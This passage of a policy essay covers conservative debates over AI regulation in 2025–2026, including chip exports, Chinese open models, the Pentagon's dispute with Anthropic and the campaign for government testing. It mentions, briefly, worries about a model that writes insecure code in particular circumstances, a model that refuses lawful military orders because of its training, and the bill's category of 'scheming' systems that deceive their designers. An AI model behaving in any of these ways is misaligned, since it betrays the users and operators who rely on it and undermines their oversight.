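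The secular version of the religious argument leaves out the most when it is applied to superintelligence. An argument about incentives may persuade an atheist that a company should be restrained, but it gives no reason for humans to keep authority over a machine that judged better than they did and had no commercial motive. Believers can appeal to a status that God gave to humans alone, while a secular defender has to base human authority on consent or on the interests of the people who would live under the machine's decisions. Those are serious reasons, but people could consent to the machine's rule, and it might serve their interests well. Under the argument from dominion, it would still be wrong for them to hand over their judgment permanently.

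## The national argument: loyalty, China and military use, 2025 to 2026

At the 2025 NatCon, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers apostates and, in the same sentence, "traitors to our nation". In the speech, which he posted online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), he also described the AI industry as "aggressively globalist". On the American right, a globalist is someone who puts world markets, foreign partners or humanity at large ahead of the home country. People can make this complaint without sharing Hawley's theology. Nearly every Republican politician worries about China, but they disagree about which policy that worry supports.

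### The charge of globalism

Miller compared AI to immigration. He said that conservatives in the Trump administration wanted strong borders against foreigners but seemed oblivious to the country's "digital borders". He argued that superintelligent systems would multiply in American data centers faster than any immigrant population, would not assimilate or start families, and would take Americans' jobs. He said that AI executives all propose a vastly expanded welfare state as the remedy for lost jobs. Miller put its cost at $20 trillion a year and doubted that the companies would keep paying for it for generations. He also expected AI tutors to teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values".

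The comparison explains why people who worry about cheap foreign labor might also worry about AI, since both can weaken workers' bargaining position. But American companies own most of the software Miller was talking about. The conflict he describes is mainly between Americans who own AI and Americans who work for a living, and having more patriotic executives would not resolve it.

Others on the right complain that the industry sells to the country's rivals, as Kremer did about chips. This complaint applies much more to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, than to the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. But both have taken money from Gulf states' investment funds, so they are not purely national enterprises.

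The last part of the charge is that the industry's leaders feel no obligation to the nation. In his closing remarks at NatCon, Bannon said he wasn't sure that people in Silicon Valley were dedicated to the United States, because some of them spoke of belonging to a network and "not really a country". He did not want them "making decisions for the American people". He may have been thinking of Srinivasan, whose book *The Network State* (2022) proposes that online communities acquire land and seek diplomatic recognition. Few executives have endorsed anything so radical, but the idea comes from within the tech right.

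### Sankar's defense of the founders

A few hours after his own speech, Miller challenged Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Sankar had just argued that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism", as Nguyen reported for The Verge. He called people in the industry globalist, secular and liberal, and said they saw the human species as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning a small program used only to start a bigger one.

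Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, thinks nations depend on exceptional leaders, in business as in politics, and that America is unusually good at producing them. He describes AI as a tool that gives workers more control over what they do, and rejects the views of both doomsayers and fantasists. His example is Panasonic Energy, where he says AI helped cut an apprenticeship from three years to three months. He also warns that the country has eight days' worth of weapons on hand when it needs 800, and says only a revival of American industry can fix this. In 2025 the Army commissioned him as a lieutenant colonel in its Reserve. Joe Lonsdale, in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons*, calls him a patriot and recommends his book *Mobilize*, about the decline of the industrial base. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, so he is not a neutral judge, but joining the Reserve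 makes Sankar a poor example of an executive with no loyalty to his country.

Sankar's record counters Miller's generalization about the people in the industry, but it doesn't address the democratic complaint, because voters can't remove a patriotic executive any more easily than a globalist one. If a newcomer can learn a trade in three months, as in the Panasonic example, more people can enter it, but an employer can also replace an experienced worker more cheaply.

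### Freeing the companies to beat China

Trump and most Republican senators draw the opposite conclusion from national loyalty, that the government should help the companies win. According to Roll Call, Rick Scott of Florida said at the Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026 that America had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but stressed its uses for the police and the military, and did not want to "fall behind China". Trump also has an economic motive, because he has staked the country's growth on AI, according to the subheading of PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026).

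The argument is that China's government is hostile, that the leader in AI will gain a military and economic advantage, and that regulation slows American developers without slowing Chinese ones. Few conservatives dispute the first two premises. Whether the third is true depends on the regulation. An age check for chatbot companions has little effect on how fast a developer can train its next model. A three-month approval process would use up half of a six-month lead for customers waiting for the model, though the developer could keep training the next one in the meantime.

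Miller attacked the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. He argued that it would end in disaster for both because neither could control a superintelligence, and the AI would be the only winner. Once both governments understood this, he said, they would not be tempted to break a global ban.

That last claim depends on how likely each government thinks disaster is. Suppose a government that expects to win counts victory as 100, ruin as −1,000 and a joint halt as 0. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence ends in ruin, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is positive if *p* is below one in eleven. Miller puts the chance of human extinction well above one half, and at that figure both sides should stop. A leader who puts the risk at one in fifty has a reason to sign the treaty and cheat. So Miller would need to persuade both governments of the danger or design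 inspections that catch cheating, and he says little about inspections in his speech. A ban on superintelligence would also leave the two countries competing over the narrower military systems that interest Ernst.

Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, gave NatCon a different answer. He complained that Americans were being told to give up everything to beat China, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". On this view, beating China would not be a victory if Americans gave up the way of life they were defending. Scott could reply that Americans couldn't choose their way of life if they were defeated.

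### Chip exports

Other conservatives want to restrict American companies because they fear China. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which of these chips companies may sell to Chinese buyers. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for giving the US government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent.

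Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will build on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The sales also pay for Nvidia's research. John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that Nvidia's H20 chip would help China's military and its AI companies. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the Senate to pass a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress dropped it from the final defense bill in December 2025. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill from its chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, to let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can block arms sales.

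Huang's argument would be stronger if the dependence lasted. A chip keeps working after the seller cuts off supplies, so a Chinese buyer can keep training models on it while China's own chip industry catches up. But the critics also need to show that a ban slows China more than it speeds up Chinese chipmaking, which is hard to measure from outside. Both sides claim to be protecting American leadership, so appeals to patriotism can't settle which policy is better.

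### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese AI. They examined open-weight models, whose trained numerical values anyone can download, run and alter. The House Select Committee on China titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

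Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was the third company in the investigation. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reported that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

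In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compared Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Lawmakers warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to remove, because a company can rename and adapt one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and warned that someone could strip the safeguards from a new Chinese model that has strong hacking skills for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

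The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, which is inconvenient but much less work than rebuilding a telephone network. The chairmen's stronger worry is about behavior that ordinary tests may miss, such as a coding model that writes insecure software in particular circumstances, and they are right that using a local server doesn't protect against this.

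The chairmen propose both nationalist policies. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which restricts the companies that use AI. They also want the government to help build American open models, and they urged Trump to back low-cost ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and the chairmen concede that no American developer offered an equivalent. This complicates the case for pre-release approval, because a federal office could hold back a new American model while businesses kept downloading Chinese ones, unless the rule also covered anyone who used a foreign model in the United States.

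### Trump and Nvidia, November 2026

Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after revelations about extramarital relationships. According to Mollman's *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*, one was with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore technology company, and investigators suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. News reports said she had used the relationship to help funnel Nvidia chips to China. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, implied that there was no evidence Huang had broken the law.

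The company's shares fell sharply, and by the end of the following week the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year. Trump then phoned a board meeting to argue for Huang's return (Tangermann 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them*). The directors voted unanimously to bring him back, and on November 23 the shares rose by more than 30 percent. Nvidia said senior government officials had given it confidence that there was no national security risk, although an independent investigation was still under way. "We have to protect our geniuses," said Steven Cheung, the White House communications director (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" (Lee 2026, *Trump Applauds NVIDIA's Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang*).

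Many of Trump's allies were appalled. Bannon asked whether the president had in effect nationalized Nvidia, and the activist Laura Loomer wrote that Huang's return would "blow back on our national security", as Scribner (2026) reported in *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker*. Senators John Cornyn of Texas, John Curtis of Utah and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called for tough oversight in the next Congress. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska opposed the reinstatement outright.

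The affair is awkward for anyone who argues, without qualification, that elected officials should overrule technology executives. Trump, an elected official, intervened in the most important personnel decision of the country's most important chip company. But he did it by telephone, without a statute, published reasons or a hearing, and on Huang's behalf. Trump's critics wanted officials to examine Huang's conduct under rules that apply to everyone. Trump was badly placed to discipline the company because his economic record depended on its share price, and the fall in the market gave him a strong reason not to wait for the investigators.

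### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration had taken a much harder line with another company earlier that year. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts this history.

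In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

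Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the company had tried to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. He announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

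The government was now making the populist accountability argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gave a more careful version for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that it can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. The Pentagon also had a practical concern, since no commander would want to call a company for an exception during an attack. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

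Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he considered Claude too unreliable for them, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For instance, officials can buy location records and other personal data from private brokers, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed account of someone's life at very low cost. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

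Other conservatives and libertarians disagreed with Hegseth. The Cato Institute joined a brief for Anthropic, and so did Ball, who had led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also filed one, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) described the government's measures as a boycott. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, saw the dispute differently. Fortune's (2026) account of his remarks explained that companies like his could keep their contracts and access to frontier models only by following the government's rules.

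### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In the California case, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government's justification was a four-page memo, mostly about Anthropic's supposed ability to tamper with Claude during operations. The government's lawyers backed away from this claim in court, and the evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had e-mailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close". She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said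 the Pentagon could choose its own supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchases, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal site, Eastman (2026) took the ruling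 as support for Hegseth's central point that the military need not rely on a supplier whose limits could interfere with operations.

The two courts partly addressed different questions. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its product. Katsas worried that a model might refuse an order because of how its developer trained it, which could happen without sabotage. That risk is real, but Lin wrote that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The rulings do conflict on whether the government had retaliated.

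On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, but Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Other agencies were less hostile. By April the National Security Agency had begun using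 Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced hacking capabilities, according to news reports that Lin cited.

### Must a company sell without conditions?

Accountability to voters requires that elected officials and their appointees decide how the country fights, and Amodei accepted this. It also gives the Pentagon a good reason to refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, which both Lin and Anthropic accepted. Hegseth went further and tried to cut Anthropic off from every business that works with the military. The accountability argument doesn't justify that, because a company that loses its contract no longer has any say over military operations.

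The argument about a veto also depends on the number of suppliers. If one company made the only usable model, its terms of use would in practice limit national defense, and voters would have reason to object. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and if that was true, Anthropic had no veto. That could change, since only a few companies train frontier models and they might all adopt the same limits. Congress could then decide whether to compel them.

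The "all lawful uses" standard is less democratic than it sounds, because Congress has legislated very little on either of the disputed subjects. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule on them is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Where no law applies, the standard leaves the choice to the executive branch. Voters control that branch through the president, but they choose a president only once every four years, weighing every issue at once, and they can't easily judge secret programs.

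Conservatives have their own reasons to defend a seller's right to refuse. Many welcomed *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a Christian designer to make websites for same-sex weddings. Amodei likewise said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do what the Pentagon asked. The cases differ because the designer wanted to turn down a commission, while Anthropic wanted to keep a customer and restrict what it did with the product. But letting the state ruin a company for declining one kind of work would also endanger the designer's freedom.

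A populist can still distrust Anthropic's position. A company that can forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance could also forbid their use for deportations, and the voters who elected Trump would have no say. Hawley makes the same objection to Flock's internal policies, and his remedy is a statute. A law limiting the government's use of AI to watch Americans would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and if one had been in place, Anthropic would have had one less condition to insist on.

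## The campaign for government testing before release, October 2025 to August 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what a customer may do with a model, a coalition of Trump supporters, pastors and AI safety groups argued that the government should test the most powerful models before any customer gets them. The campaign began with a call to ban building one kind of AI. By May 2026, its conservative wing was asking Trump to require developers to get government approval before releasing a dangerous model.

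### A ban on building superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, released a short statement (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The most prominent signers, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

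The statement's two conditions give scientists and the public a veto each. A populist would care most about the public's veto, because it applies the accountability argument to the decision whether to build the technology at all. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge when either condition has been met. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, turned the idea into a bill to ban superintelligence.

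People who fear that developers could lose control of a superintelligence have good reason to prefer a ban on development to a test before release. A model that developers can't control could do harm while still inside the company, before any official had tested it.

### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a different kind of measure three weeks earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Engineers estimate that figure by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion values and 20 trillion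 fragments takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would cover it. It would not cover a model with 100 billion values trained on the same text, which takes a tenth as many operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

Developers would have to join the program and give the department whatever it requested, which could include the system's code, training data, model weights, and details of its design and training. A company that substantially modifies a covered system also counts as a developer, so the bill would apply to some American businesses that adapt large Chinese models. Nobody could release a covered system, even as a free download, without complying. The fine for withholding material or releasing the system anyway would be at least $1 million a day, with no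 maximum. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, less than 2 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

The department would test how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign enemy or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets. The testing would be classified and include attacks by specialists as skilled as real criminals or spies. Outside assessors would take part where feasible.

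Some of these dangers are much easier to test for than others. Testers can find out whether a model helps someone break into a power company's computers, but no laboratory can measure how it will affect the labor market. The definition of lost control includes any case where a system acts against its operator's instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200.

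The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill doesn't let it refuse a model because of the results. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that failed every test. The bill also doesn't require the tests to be finished before release. It makes testing compulsory but doesn't require pre-release approval, which would be the next level of public control.

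The bill could later lead to a government approval requirement. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and update it every year. The plan would also have to propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware. *Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, pointed out that the bill provides no new funding and no formal power to regulate. The blog still called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and thought it certain to grow into active regulation.

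The program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill itself would not nationalize anything, and Congress would need to pass another law to do so. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee and had still not become law in September 2026, when there was a push for a Senate vote. The table of contents of a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office lists a title with the same main headings as this bill, next to a title for the GUARD Act.

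### The Pro-Human declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a much longer list of demands containing 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition behind the declaration wrote it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, and adds that people must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly and that no AI may have legal personhood. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives would face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

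Two of the principles concern testing. Chatbots would have to be tested before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control would need independent review by a body with the power to prohibit them before anyone developed them. The Risk Evaluation Act includes neither rule.

Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim signed again, this time alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. More than 900 individuals and 313 organizations have now signed the declaration. They include at least one industry insider, Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's AI division. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, supported the spirit of the principles but published its own statement, with more about workers' rights.

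Michael Toscano, who had spoken about China at NatCon, made the conservative case for the principles. He said AI should serve the family, the American worker and the common good, and accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". This accusation is awkward for a campaign that wants the same government to decide which models are safe. The declaration partly avoids this difficulty by demanding that AI companies have no undue influence over the rules, and that neither a company nor the government decide alone how AI transforms society.

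The signers also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, such as human extinction. But a parent worried about suicide and a scientist worried about rogue machines can both support a rule that requires companies to test their products for dangers before selling them.

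### How Humans First began

The group that organized the May letter to Trump started as a nonpartisan project. Joe Allen, Bannon's transhumanism editor, was summing up his views as "humans first" by May 2025. He thought the researchers who warned of catastrophe were exaggerating, but found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. He says he began discussing such a movement that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

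Humans First opened to the public in March with a left-wing coalition, run by the progressive organizer Alexander McCoy, and a right-wing one. Spitfire News described an early meeting in a church where the audience seemed to lean liberal and the three organizers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in the back corner. The speakers asked politicians to pledge not to take money from a list of "Big AI" companies that included Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic.

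The center's staff had asked people in the field who could lead the conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. She had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later founded several groups to support Trump. She also promoted the false theory that Obama was born abroad and denied that Trump lost the 2020 election. She helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to gather large numbers of ordinary people.

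In April, Humans First rebranded as a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair and began turning the left-wing coalition into a separate group. Kremer explained that the two sides use different language and activists won't follow leaders they don't trust. Transformer reported that criticism from conservatives close to the White House also seemed to be a significant reason. Allen, who wanted a movement outside both parties, left over the split.

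### The letter of May 2026

On May 15 Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by Kremer, Bannon and about 60 others. They asked him for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. More than half of the signers were pastors or other church leaders. Signers also included Steinhauser, Toscano, Geoffrey Miller, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

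The signers argued that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". They noted that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and asked for the same care with models that can help someone design a biological weapon or manipulate financial markets (both passages quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). They also objected on democratic grounds to any corporation having "unilateral authority" to release technology that could affect the country's security and stability (quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*).

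The comparison with aircraft is useful, but it only partly supports the signers. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An approval system can fail when the agency depends on the company for its knowledge, and AI developers know far more about their models than any official does. Engineers also understand how aircraft fly much better than anyone understands why large models behave as they do.

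Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that most of the White House held the opposite view, and that even the officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounted that late that month Trump abruptly postponed an order on voluntary testing after the White House had invited technology executives to the signing. The version he signed on June 2 gave the government less time with each model than the draft had. The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. The signed order banned mandatory licensing and so ruled out what the letter had asked for.

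OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for security tests, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The campaigners objected that a company could stop cooperating whenever it liked. On July 30, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Steinhauser joined the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others in asking the administration to investigate. They hoped an investigation would lead to clear rules on testing before deployment and to oversight of the release of seriously dangerous models.

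### Who paid for Humans First

Within hours of the letter's publication, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was "the witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement started by effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and the movement's donors have funded much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. Jordan Schachtel made the accusation outright in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, calling Humans First a censorship project by the left presented as populism. An astroturf campaign poses as a grassroots movement to hide its sponsors.

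The Daily Wire focused on left-wing activists instead. Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?* that one prominent organizer had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump, and that another had turned out voters for Kamala Harris. The group's website also used Action Network, software sold for progressive organizing. In July, Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centers.

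Employees of the Center for AI Safety founded Humans First, and the center lent it money. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but declined to say how large it was. By early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too.

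Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. No published record shows a direct gift from Moskovitz to Humans First. Her claim of independence is harder to accept, because the center's staff had incorporated Humans First only that January, and it still owed the center money in the summer. Humans First didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders.

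The charge of a hidden left-wing network is weaker. Humans First began as an openly nonpartisan group, which explains both its left-wing coalition and its progressive software. Fox's finding is more awkward for Kremer because it came after the rebranding, but people of every party object to data centers near their homes. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 people, few of whom knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, who opposes the campaign, attended a protest in West Virginia and concluded in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* that the organization was "off to a slow start". Both accounts suggest that much of the anger is local and real, and that Kremer controls it less than a movement's leader might claim.

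The campaign's positions also do not closely match its alleged sponsors' interests. In an early pledge, it told politicians to refuse Anthropic's money. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the campaign proposed visa restrictions in October 2026, which a front for Bay Area philanthropists would be unlikely to do.

### What the funding can and can't show

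Who paid for the letter that gave the warning doesn't affect whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether companies should test their own products. Readers can judge both questions from the evidence about the models and the companies' record.

The money matters more when the campaigners ask to be trusted. Kremer claims to represent the movement that elected Trump, and anyone deciding whether to believe her should know that safety researchers went looking for a conservative to lead the group. Money could also influence the details of a rule. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a reason to check whether an approval system would make it easier for Anthropic to get approval than for its rivals, though people should check that in any case.

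The same questions apply to the accusers, so donors' interests cannot settle the argument. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, another group in the political fight over AI. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes left-of-center causes and grants in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI. Meta, OpenAI and investors allied with Trump have backed super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, to oppose strict regulation. On the other side, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, announced a $15 million project in July to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

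### Approval as a power over speech

Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, accepts most of the campaigners' complaint and calls the heads of the technology companies "robber barons". But he thinks giving the federal government the power to approve models would make things worse, because AI has become part of the country's "knowledge infrastructure". People ask chatbots about elections, medicine and religion, so an official who decides which models they may use can influence the answers without banning any statement.

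His main example is the Internal Revenue Service. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general found that the agency had singled out applications for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny over words such as "Tea Party" in the groups' names. Maginnis says 292 conservative groups were singled out and stresses the years of delay. In 2017 the inspector general reported that the agency had also singled out groups with names associated with the left, such as "Occupy". That doesn't weaken his argument, since he fears that any party could abuse the power. He adds that in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors in the FBI's applications to surveil a former Trump campaign adviser.

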